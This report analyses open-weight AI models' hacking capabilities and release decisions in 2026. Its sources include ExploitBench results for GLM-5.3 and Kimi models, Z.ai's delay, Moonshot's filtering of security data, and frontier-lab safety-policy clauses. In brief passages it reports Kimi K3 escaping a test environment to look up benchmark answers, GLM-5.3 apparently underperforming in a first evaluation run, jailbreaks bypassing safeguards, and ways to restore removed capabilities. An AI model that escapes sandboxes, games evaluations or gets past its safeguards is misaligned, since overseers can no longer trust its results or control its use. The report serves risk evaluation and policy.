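ExploitBench has 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. A program runs the exploit and records what it achieved, from triggering a crash to making the computer run any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot had promised for the end of July, scored 32% in CAISI's tests, ahead of GLM-5.2, which made it the better baseline for a release in late August. Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

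Japan's AI Safety Institute ran its own ExploitBench tests on both GLM models and published the results on 30 October. The figures below come from 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) and are for one attempt at each task.

| | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 16 | 3.37 | 5.22 | 8.34 |
| Tasks in which it reached the top level of five | 0 | 1 | 8 |
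| Tasks in which it reached the third level or better | 5 | 19 | 31 |

The average rose about two and a half times, but the change at the top level matters more to an attacker. In seven of its eight successes at that level, GLM-5.3 could run any code, and in the eighth it could control which instruction the program carried out next. GLM-5.2 did neither on any of the 41 tasks. It might still be able to occasionally, since a model with a 7% chance on each task would fail all 41 about one time in twenty, but even 7% is far below GLM-5.3's rate of 20%.

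The institute nearly reached the opposite conclusion. In its first run, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2. The logs showed that GLM-5.3 had submitted no code for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks. The testers changed three settings, mostly to do with whether the model could see its own earlier reasoning, and ran both models again. They could not tell which change had altered the result. A developer that stopped after the first run could have honestly reported that GLM-5.3 was less dangerous than a model that was already public.

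ExploitBench has limits as a measure of harm. It runs V8 alone, without the other protections in a real browser that an attacker must also defeat. The flaws it tests are also public, so models may have seen descriptions of them, or working exploits, during training, and memorisation could account for part of GLM-5.3's gain. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a separate test by the security company Irregular, in which models looked for flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. Memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful GLM-5.3 runs that Irregular examined. Memorisation may be as useful as ingenuity to a criminal attacking computers that lack old patches, but it would help less against undiscovered flaws.

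Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen simulated multi-stage attacks based on real incidents. The model completed three at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an open-weight model. It used a foothold in one application to get into internal services, coordinated several machines, and repaired its own scripts when they failed. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models. Irregular first saw similar progress in closed models with GPT-5.2, released eight months before GLM-5.3.

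CAISI published its own assessment on 17 September and judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. GLM-5.3 scored about 9.8 out of 16 on ExploitBench, but CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task, which makes its figure higher than the Japanese one for the same ability. Twelve days later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) published Anthropic's analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits by itself, and that its safeguards were weak. In their view, the weak safeguards significantly increase the hacking ability available to malicious people.

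That overstates how much the safeguards mattered. Stronger refusals would have stopped casual users and people using Z.ai's hosted service, but a competent attacker who has the weights can remove refusals of any strength. Most of the added risk from such attackers came from publishing the weights of a model this capable. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison, but two government institutes and Irregular support its finding on capability.

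### Finding flaws and exploiting them

GLM-5.3's results also varied across hacking tasks. On CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, it scored 84.5%, slightly above the 83.8% of Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to eWeek. It was well behind on ExploitBench, where it scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In ExploitGym, a six-hour test, it completed 130 attack-building tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. These are Z.ai's own figures, and they suggest that GLM-5.3 had caught up with the best closed models at finding flaws but not at turning them into attacks.

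Defenders mainly need to find flaws, while attackers also need to exploit them, so averaging a model's scores on the two skills would hide the difference that matters most. A model that was excellent at finding flaws but useless at exploiting them would have a respectable average, and it would be a fairly good model to publish.

But training may not keep the two skills apart. Z.ai rewarded GLM-5.3 for finding flaws, and its ability to build exploits rose more than the company intended, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai said the model's hacking skills emerged during training. If so, other developers that train their models hard on programming and bug-hunting may reach the same level without aiming for it. Withholding such a model would then gain less time, because rivals would soon have one too. A developer also cannot assume that its new model is comparable to the old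 one just because it never tried to make the new one dangerous.

### Counting what a public model could become

The argument for calling GLM-5.3 comparable to GLM-5.2 is that anyone could have trained GLM-5.2 to the same level. If so, the capability was already within reach in June, and publishing GLM-5.3 only spared other people the expense and skilled work of the extra training. R(S), the risk from the models already public, should include the harm people could do with improved versions of them.

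Nobody has published the cost of that training, but the prices of running the models give a rough idea. A model learns such skills by attempting tasks and being rewarded when it succeeds, and much of the expense is in running the attempts. AISI paid about $6 for each of the hacking tasks that GLM-5.2 solved reliably, and the Japanese institute estimated almost $17 for each of GLM-5.3's longer ExploitBench tasks. If the extra training took between 100,000 and a million attempts at such prices, it would have cost between $0.6 million and $17 million. The number of attempts is a guess, and the estimate leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the computing needed to update the model. It also uses retail prices, which probably exceed what a company pays to run its own hardware.

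A rich criminal group could afford the lower part of that range, and a government could afford all of it. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss assumed an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget. Skill is likely to be a greater obstacle than money. *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained the model with two open-source tools, slime and SAO, so part of the method is free to everyone. But the company also used AI agents to build simulated workstations and invent programming problems for the model to practise on, and an outsider would have to recreate those exercises. The outsider would also start from the published GLM-5.2, which already includes its earlier training, whereas Z.ai may have started from a different point.

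OpenAI's results give reason to doubt that this potential was easy to foresee. Extra training on hacking challenges had barely improved gpt-oss. Z.ai started from a better model, GLM-5.2's base, gave it far more varied practice, and achieved a large gain. A small fine-tuning study in June might well have found little improvement, leading an evaluator to underestimate what GLM-5.2 could become.

Even if somebody else would eventually have done the training, withholding GLM-5.3 could have prevented some harm in the meantime. Suppose its weights add $10 million of damage in each of the first six months.

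| What others would have done without GLM-5.3's weights | Damage prevented by withholding them |
|---|---|
| Nobody publishes an equivalent | $60 million |
| An even chance that somebody publishes one after three months | $45 million |
| Somebody certainly publishes one after three months | $30 million |
| Somebody publishes one on the same day | Nothing |

Only the last row fully supports the no-added-risk claim. The table also assumes that whoever trains the equivalent model shares it. A criminal group that spent millions on a better hacking tool might keep it private, which would leave other criminals no better equipped. Z.ai, by contrast, gave the finished model to everyone.

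If what GLM-5.2 could become belongs in the baseline for GLM-5.3, it also belonged in the risk of publishing GLM-5.2. CAISI measured GLM-5.2 as it stood in June, and that version could not complete a full V8 exploit in the later Japanese test. An evaluator who ignores that potential at the first release and treats it as already present at the second never counts the step from 0 to 8 successes. This would be another form of the ratchet described earlier. A developer can defensibly count potential or leave it out, provided it does the same for both releases.

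### How long defenders have

When a closed model gains a dangerous skill before any open one does, defenders can use the closed model to find flaws, write patches and get people to install them. AISI therefore calls the gap between closed and open models a preparation time. For each skill, this time starts when defenders get access to the closed model and ends when a comparable model's weights become public.

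The head start in building exploits lasted nearly five months. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview in April through Project Glasswing, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights about two weeks after the August announcement. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software in that time. AISI had warned in July that its estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag for open models might not apply to Mythos Preview's jump in ability, because no open model had yet matched it. GLM-5.3 roughly matched it within that range, although newer closed models had moved ahead again by then.

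The extra time is useful only if defenders fix the flaws they find. Suppose there are 10,000 serious flaws and defenders fix a tenth of the remaining ones each month. About 6,600 are left after four months, and two more months of delay would reduce that to 5,300. If defenders fix only 2% a month, about 9,200 are left after four months, and the extra two months remove fewer than 400. Withholding a model therefore protects people mainly when defenders work quickly, and it can do little for software whose makers have gone out of business.

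Anyone can study a published patch to learn what was wrong, and then attack computers that have not installed it. ExploitBench measures almost exactly this ability, since the model receives the patch along with the flawed program. The October report that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox's fixes into attacks before users received them shows that the danger extends beyond V8. So a flaw that Glasswing's members found in May and repaired in June could still be dangerous in September on any machine that had not been updated. As models get better at hacking, organisations need to install patches faster, and software makers need to write more of them.

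Withholding GLM-5.3 would have extended the preparation time only until someone else published an equally good model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had already raised the best open score on ExploitBench from 21% to 32% in about a month. In June, Z.ai's founder forecast that an open model would match Anthropic's Claude Fable by the end of the year, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Fable 5 had come out that month, so the forecast implied a gap of less than seven months. These figures suggest that a single developer could reasonably hope to gain a few months by withholding a model, but hardly a year.

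Not all defenders get this time, either, because Glasswing was open only to organisations that Anthropic chose. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued that developers of open-source software and small security teams should have such tools too. Its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, in 269 projects, and it offered to scan the code of open-source projects. But a company can scan code, or let small teams use its model, without publishing any weights, so these results support wide access more than they support open weights.

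Hugging Face's investigation of a break-in is a stronger example for open weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the break-in involved OpenAI's models, and that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate it after the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests for help. Defenders need to handle malicious code and describe attacks in detail, so a hosted service's safeguards may block them as if they were attackers. But Hugging Face managed with GLM-5.2, which was already public, so the case does not show what it would have lost if Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.3.

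### The dispute over open models

In June, before GLM-5.3 came out, Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that a weaker model criminals can run privately matters more than a stronger one they cannot get. In Saxe's view, most cybercrime does not depend on one difficult task, but a private AI agent could help with many of the tasks involved, from breaking into a network to spreading through it. This is a reason not to judge a release by ExploitBench alone. If GLM-5.2 was already good enough for most of that work, GLM-5.3 added less than its higher score suggests, except for attackers who need new exploits.

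Kimi K3 made the argument political in July. After reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models, dozens of technology companies signed a letter defending open weights. The signatories included Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, and OpenAI. *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) quotes their view that open systems make AI "more accessible, adaptable and widely available". It also quotes a representative of nearly 200 start-ups, who called a ban an existential threat to hundreds of companies.

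Some people accused Anthropic of wanting such a ban to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had never advocated one. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States has, whether or not it published the weights. Instead of a ban, he wanted export controls on chips, action against companies that train their models on a rival's outputs, and mandatory safety tests for both open and closed models, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (Constantin, 2026).

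The two sides disagreed less than their public dispute suggested. Banning American companies from using Chinese models would deprive law-abiding firms of cheap tools, while a criminal abroad could still download the same files. One can oppose that ban, as the letter did, and still think that a developer should not publish a model with a dangerous skill. OpenAI appears to have held both views. On 17 August, less than a month after the letter and three days after Z.ai's announcement, its president, Greg Brockman, warned publicly about open models with hacking skills near the state of the art. The harder disagreement is over who should decide when a skill is too dangerous to release, and mandatory tests would not settle it unless somebody also set a limit that a model must not exceed.

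Others think withholding is hopeless. A column in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urged governments to prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. This is probably right in the long run, given how quickly open models have followed closed ones. But the column also expects better defences to take a lot of work, and if they take a long time to build, delaying bad actors by a few months has some value even if they eventually get the models.

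### Attacks so far

In October, Nathan Lambert, co-author of *The ATOM Report*, was more sceptical in a post called *The cyber risk discourse is broken*, saying he saw little public evidence of serious attacks. Earlier reports give this view some support. Axios reported in June that the AI-made exploits researchers had found in real use were still poor. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. That attack came before GLM-5.3's weights were public, so the attackers cannot have used that model. The Japanese institute mentions a reported case in which attackers installed an open-weight model on hijacked cloud computers, which would also spare them the cost of running it.

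None of these cases shows serious harm from GLM-5.3 in particular. That is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, because a sudden wave of successful attacks would have been hard to miss. It is weaker evidence about smaller effects, because much of what we know about AI-assisted hacking comes from companies such as Anthropic reporting on their own customers, and no company can report in this way on a criminal who runs GLM-5.3 on a private machine. Investigators can sometimes recover traces from the victim's network, as Dream did, but a finished exploit rarely shows which model helped write it.

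The period is also short, since Z.ai published the weights at the end of August. Attackers need time to learn a tool and choose targets, and victims often discover a break-in months later. An evaluator could learn more by tracking how soon attackers exploit a flaw after its patch comes out, which security companies can measure without knowing which tools the attackers used. If that interval shortened sharply after August, GLM-5.3 would be a possible cause, but so would the closed models that improved over the same months.

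## Delays and removed capabilities at Z.ai and Moonshot in 2026

A developer that intends to publish a model's weights can delay them for more testing or publish a version that is worse at something dangerous. Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks in August 2026. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced the model on 23 October, and published its weights on 4 November. By then, anyone had been able to download GLM-5.3 for more than two months.

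### Z.ai's reasons for waiting

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and released the weights on 28 August. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the company wrote in its model card that the model's hacking abilities had improved faster than expected, with the largest gains "further up the exploitation chain", where an attacker turns a flaw into a working attack. Z.ai wanted time to finish its security assessments and strengthen the safeguards.

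Selected security partners had access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments during the delay. Z.ai planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users under a "trusted access" programme. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that ordinary customers could use the model through a subscription or a programming interface before the weights came out. The delay therefore mainly affected people who wanted to run or modify the model themselves.

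Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, to Wagner's knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously cited safety in public as a reason to delay releasing weights. Wagner saw this as a sign that Chinese developers were getting better at managing the risks of open models. Concordia AI also worked with Z.ai on the risk framework by Tse and colleagues, so it is not a detached observer.

The reason Z.ai gave for the delay was more unusual than the delay's length. Thinking Machines had held back Inkling-Small's weights for about as long in July. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, according to Scientific American, so Z.ai's delay was only about four days longer than the gap Moonshot had planned a month earlier.

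### What the two weeks bought

Z.ai's search for flaws in 269 software projects had produced its published results before the delay began. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) names Tsinghua and Nankai universities and six security companies, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, as partners in the search, which found old bugs in Android, Windows and macOS. The totals count flaws that testers had confirmed, and it is unclear how many of these the software makers had fixed by 28 August.

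The delay gave those makers two more weeks before strangers could search the same code with their own copies of GLM-5.3. In the earlier example of 10,000 serious flaws, defenders who fix 10% of the remaining flaws each month would fix about 500 in two weeks, while those who fix 2% a month would fix about 100.

The work on safeguards seems to have achieved less. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. A month after the weights were released, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Better safeguards would mostly have helped on Z.ai's own service. According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control the model's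 use once the weights were public. The trusted access programme cannot restrict someone with a private copy.

A delay can also be useful because the developer may find a reason not to release the weights. Z.ai made changing its mind harder by promising, when it announced the model, to release the weights in about two weeks. It could still have broken that promise if the assessment had gone badly, whereas publishing on the first day would have removed the option to withhold them.

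While Z.ai was holding back GLM-5.3, it published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a version with fewer than half as many parameters, under the permissive MIT licence. People had already been using Flash under the name Ox Alpha without knowing who made it. Publishing the weights may have been reasonable if Flash was much worse at hacking than GLM-5.3, but an attacker who wanted a cheaper model did not have to wait.

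The larger model's licence has one safety condition, which requires companies with annual revenue above $10 billion to pass a security review before offering GLM-5.3 to others as a hosted service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). This could affect casual misuse, because a large cloud company serves many people, but a criminal group can ignore the condition.

### What Moonshot removed

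Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by giving Kimi K3 much more training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The company noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rose steadily with this training. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) summarises Moonshot's explanation that the ability came partly from security material mixed into the general mid-training data and partly from security tasks used in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

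To measure the effect, Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. It used xdev-bench-hard, an internal set of tasks based on real flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, Node.js and the mail server Exim. According to Antipov (2026), in *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса*, the model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It must build an exploit that runs code of its own choosing in an isolated environment and retrieves a hidden piece of text. It has up to three attempts and no strict time limit.

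| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The figures for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's model come from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), and Moonshot measured all of them. Outsiders have been able to test the released model since November, but they cannot repeat the comparison with the version that kept its hacking skills, because Moonshot did not publish that version.

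Moonshot's test is probably easier than its name suggests. When the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench in July, it didn't run arbitrary code in any of the 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 on average, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Yet K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks, all of which require running arbitrary code. So K3.1 Pro's 81% score doesn't mean it could break into four out of five programs an attacker might choose.

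Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It argued that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that open models help organisations inspect old software that rarely gets a security review. Moonshot is measuring marginal risk against the best closed models. As with Kimi K3, that baseline is too generous, because the closed models keep their safeguards.

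A three-month lag would also demand little of other developers if they adopted it as a rule. Epoch AI measured an average lag of about four months in 2026, so most of the best open models would already have complied. Because closed models keep improving, the rule would permit a more dangerous open model every few months. It would at least guarantee defenders some time with each new capability before anyone could run it privately.

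### What nine and a half points are worth

Removing the material cancelled about a sixth of the improvement from K3 to K3.1 Pro. Moonshot's score rose 47.7 points, instead of the 57.2 it would have risen without the removal. The released model fails on 19% of the tasks, twice the 9.5% rate of the version that kept the material, but an attacker can retry the tasks it fails.

The formula that OpenAI's researchers used for repeated attempts by gpt-oss gives a rough estimate of how much retrying helps, if every task is equally hard and the attempts are independent. The unfiltered version solves 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, which implies that a single attempt succeeds about 54% of the time. The filtered version solves 81%, which implies about 43%. With five attempts, the filtered version would solve roughly 94% of the tasks, more than the unfiltered version solves in three. Real tasks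 differ in difficulty and models repeat their mistakes, so the filtered version probably needs more extra attempts than this, and it may be unable to solve some tasks. For the rest, the removal mostly makes an attack slower and more expensive.

The 9.5-point drop also overstates the protection, because attackers can choose another model. On Moonshot's test, the unfiltered K3.1 Pro would have been the best open model listed, 4.8 points ahead of DeepSeek's. The removal put it 4.7 points behind DeepSeek's, so an attacker who picks the highest-scoring open model lost only 4.8 points.

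The benefit would have been larger if DeepSeek had done the same. This assumes that DeepSeek did not filter V4.1-Flash and that filtering would have lowered its score by 9.5 points too.

| Who removes the material | K3.1 Pro | V4.1-Flash | Best score open to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90.5% | 85.7% | 90.5% |
| Moonshot only | 81.0% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| DeepSeek only | 90.5% | 76.2% | 90.5% |
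| Both | 81.0% | 76.2% | 81.0% |

In this example, DeepSeek would not lower the best score by filtering alone, but would lower it by another 4.7 points if Moonshot had already filtered. So each developer's restraint can make the other's more worthwhile. The table leaves out GLM-5.3, which might reduce or eliminate these gains if it scored well on the same test.

GLM-5.3 is also easier to run than K3.1 Pro. It has 753 billion parameters, compared with K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion, and needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, according to KIberblick. K3.1 Pro would need about 800 gigabytes with the same compression. Even before Moonshot weakened K3.1 Pro, an attacker who wanted a private hacking tool had little reason to choose it unless it was better at some other part of the job.

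### Whether removed knowledge stays removed

The best-known evidence for filtering training data comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch after filtering out text that could help someone make a biological weapon. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models with safeguards added after training, and they lost no measurable ability in other subjects. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or found through a search tool.

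Filters make mistakes, and a large model may learn a good deal from the few dangerous documents they miss. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) tests a method that tolerates such mistakes better. During training, the method steers what a model learns from suspect documents into a separate set of parameters, which the developer then deletes. In small models trained on Wikipedia, restoring the deleted biology knowledge took seven times as many training steps as restoring it after an ordinary method of making a finished model forget.

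Removing security material, as Moonshot did, may limit a model less than removing material about pathogens. Knowledge about a pathogen consists largely of specific facts, which a model cannot work out from unrelated text. Building an exploit depends much more on general skill at reading code, finding errors and carrying out long tasks, all of which Moonshot wanted to keep. Moonshot's own results suggest that this general skill accounts for most of the gain, since the score more than doubled without the security material.

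Moonshot also started from Kimi K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks. Removing material from later training does not erase what K3 had learned. K3's weights are public too, so someone with enough money and skill could give it similar training with the security material left in.

Nobody has shown how hard it would be to restore the missing 9.5 points. Antipov notes that Moonshot provided no independent evidence that the reduction would last, and that others could train the model on specialised data. Moonshot could help settle this by running a test like OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss on both versions and measuring how much training the filtered one needs to catch up.

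Another developer's unfiltered model makes it easier to restore a removed capability. Without one, an attacker has to collect and check examples of working exploits. With GLM-5.3, the attacker can have the model write exploits, run them to see which work, and train K3.1 Pro on those. Developers already train models on each other's outputs for ordinary purposes, as Thinking Machines did with Kimi K2.5. An attacker could also skip the training and paste GLM-5.3's explanation of a technique into K3.1 Pro's prompt, a weakness O'Brien and colleagues found in their filtered models. In most cases, though, it would be simpler to use GLM-5.3 for the whole attack.

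### Did anyone follow?

Both steps gave little direct protection, so much of the case for them depends on whether they influenced other developers. Moonshot's announcement is the most likely example of such influence. It came ten weeks after Z.ai's and also named hacking as a reason for changing an open release. But Moonshot chose a different measure, and its 12-day wait for the weights is little evidence of copying because it had planned a ten-day wait for Kimi K3 before Z.ai's delay.

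Moonshot also had its own reasons to look careful. In July, the White House had accused it of using banned Nvidia chips. In August, Kimi K3 drew scrutiny after it escaped from a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. A week before the October announcement, the Chinese government had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting tools that find software flaws. Z.ai's example may also have influenced Moonshot, but the timing alone does not prove it.

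The evidence that no common standard had formed is clearer. DeepSeek's openly available V4.1-Flash scored higher than Moonshot's own model did after Moonshot weakened it. Moonshot also released K3.1 Pro, which was far better at hacking than Kimi K3, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that the company put the weights on Hugging Face for anyone to deploy.

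The government's position was also unsettled. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights and evidently had not considered DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. In July Xi Jinping had called for both open source and "security and controllability" in one speech. Webster thought that cyber threats to Chinese interests could lead Beijing to favour control. The October proposal fits that prediction, since it cites risks to critical infrastructure and core government systems, but nothing in it indicates that it was based on Z.ai's delay.

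Chinese developers have a practical reason to prefer short delays and filtering to withholding weights altogether. Export controls limit their supply of chips, so they struggle to serve users while training the next model. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights lets other companies host the model, so it can reach more users than Moonshot could serve alone. A two-week delay preserves most of these benefits, as does filtering if the model keeps its general programming ability.

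That makes both steps easy to copy, but taking them does not show that a developer would accept a serious loss for safety. Moonshot's comparison may be the more useful example because it gives other developers something specific to report. Maier suggests asking both open and closed developers for the same pair of scores, from training with and without the security material. A developer would have to pay for a second version of the relevant training, but its customers and competitors could then see how much dangerous ability it had removed and how much remained.

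## Company policies and laws that compare a model with those already released

Moonshot chose its own baseline for Kimi K3.1 Pro and explained the choice when it announced the model. Six other developers had already included comparisons with other companies' models in their safety policies, which describe the dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if a model has one. Williams and colleagues found these six clauses in October 2025, when thirteen organisations had published such a policy. They report no case of a company using its clause to lower its safeguards.

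Companies revise these documents often. Google DeepMind changed its wording twice in 2025, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) already refers to further updates. OpenAI's April 2025 clause appears to be still in force. Meta has a newer document, which Tse and colleagues cite as version 2 of its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, so its 2025 test may no longer apply. The other entries in the table give the wording from October 2025, which those companies may also have changed since.

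| Developer and date | What the company compares its model with | What the comparison can change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival's dangerous model with weaker safeguards | The safeguards OpenAI requires of itself |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A rival's model that has crossed a danger threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | The safeguards Anthropic requires of itself |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models with weaker security | How closely the company guards its weights |
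| Meta, February 2025 | Any other means of carrying out the same attack | Whether the model counts as critical |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Available tools, including open-weight models | Whether the model has a dangerous capability, and at what level |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Whether the model crosses a danger threshold |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use the comparison with already released models to relax their safeguards for a dangerous model, while Meta, Microsoft and Amazon use it earlier, to decide whether a model counts as dangerous. The earlier decision matters more for open weights, because a developer that publishes its weights gives up most of its safeguards anyway.

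### Relaxing safeguards after a rival's release

OpenAI's clause applies when another developer releases a model at the High or Critical danger level in OpenAI's policy without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first rigorously confirm that the risk had changed. It could then lower its own requirements only if it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announces the change publicly, keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

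OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An increase in smaller harms, such as fake nude images of classmates, would therefore not prevent an adjustment. The public announcement could make the company reluctant to use the clause because, as Williams and colleagues point out, a company can hardly tell a court that a harm was unforeseeable after recognising the risk, guarding against it and later weakening its protection.

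The clause drew criticism within a day of publication. Fortune (2025) sought comment from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks.

OpenAI's rule of staying more protective than the other developer prevents one kind of race to the bottom. Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 10, and three companies scored 9, 8 and 3. If the two stricter companies followed the rule, they could weaken their safeguards to just above 3 but no lower. If the third company published its weights, though, its score would fall close to 0, and almost any filter on a hosted model would be more protective.

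The same condition makes it hard for OpenAI to use the clause to publish weights. If users can remove a second open model's refusals, that model is no more protective than the first, unless its developer has also taken a more durable measure, such as filtering the training data. The clause therefore applies mainly to hosted models. OpenAI did not need it for gpt-oss, which it had rated below High.

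OpenAI also measures some dangers against a fixed baseline. Its High threshold in biology compares the help a model gives with the help available from tools in 2021. A model would still be rated High if other open models could already do the same, so OpenAI can loosen its safeguards in response to rivals' releases, but the rating stays the same. The hacking threshold has no baseline year. It covers models that remove "existing bottlenecks" to scaling up attacks, and someone could argue that GLM-5.3 has already removed them.

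OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with California and European law, uses the same 2021 baseline for biology and the same undated wording for hacking. Its rules on accepting risk and on safety measures have no clause about competitors. OpenAI's legal commitments may therefore be stricter on this point than its own policy.

OpenAI showed no public sign of using the clause in 2026 and was instead adding safeguards. By August, one of its unreleased models had recently broken into Hugging Face, and another, Astra, seemed close to the Critical level for hacking. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promises changes to the policy and describes new monitoring that adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it covers. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026)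 reports that the company had concluded the policy no longer fitted the systems it was building.

On 1 September, four days after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, OpenAI rated Astra Critical and required stronger safeguards for it, according to its *Path to Astra*. This is only weak evidence of restraint, since nobody had shown that GLM-5.3 was comparable to Astra. OpenAI was still working on a framework for its new practices at the end of September, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

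In the 2023 version of its clause, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions only if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. It broadened the clause in October 2024. By May 2025 the clause covered any developer that posed a serious risk to the world because it had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

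This clause is close to the no-added-risk claim, but the other model does not have to be public yet. A forecast that a rival will soon pass the threshold is enough, so, as described earlier, each company can excuse itself by pointing to what it expects the others to do. The clause also does not require the company to stay more protective than the rival.

Anthropic's clause, however, includes a duty that the other five lack. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including its own contribution, and "invest significantly" in persuading the US government to reduce that overall risk. This at least addresses the total, although Anthropic could lobby hard and still fail.

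An occasion to use the clause may have arisen almost at once. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that DeepSeek's open R1 model, updated in May 2025, outperformed Claude Opus 4 on aggregate benchmarks, although Anthropic had thought Opus 4 potentially dangerous enough to need stricter protection. Anthropic is not known to have relaxed that protection in response. But the benchmarks did not measure help with weapons, so they could not show that R1 had passed Anthropic's threshold.

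In September 2025, Google DeepMind said it might lower a model's security against theft if the model's capabilities were not meaningfully different from those of "other publicly available models that have weaker security", or if it judged that the benefits of openly releasing the model's weights outweighed the risks. Google DeepMind's is the only one of the three relaxation clauses that expressly considers publishing weights.

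The comparison is sound if the other model has open weights, because a thief would gain little by stealing a model when anyone can download a comparable one. It is weaker if the other model is only hosted, even if its security is poor, because its weights are not public until somebody steals them. A theft from Google DeepMind could then be the first to put such a capability into private hands.

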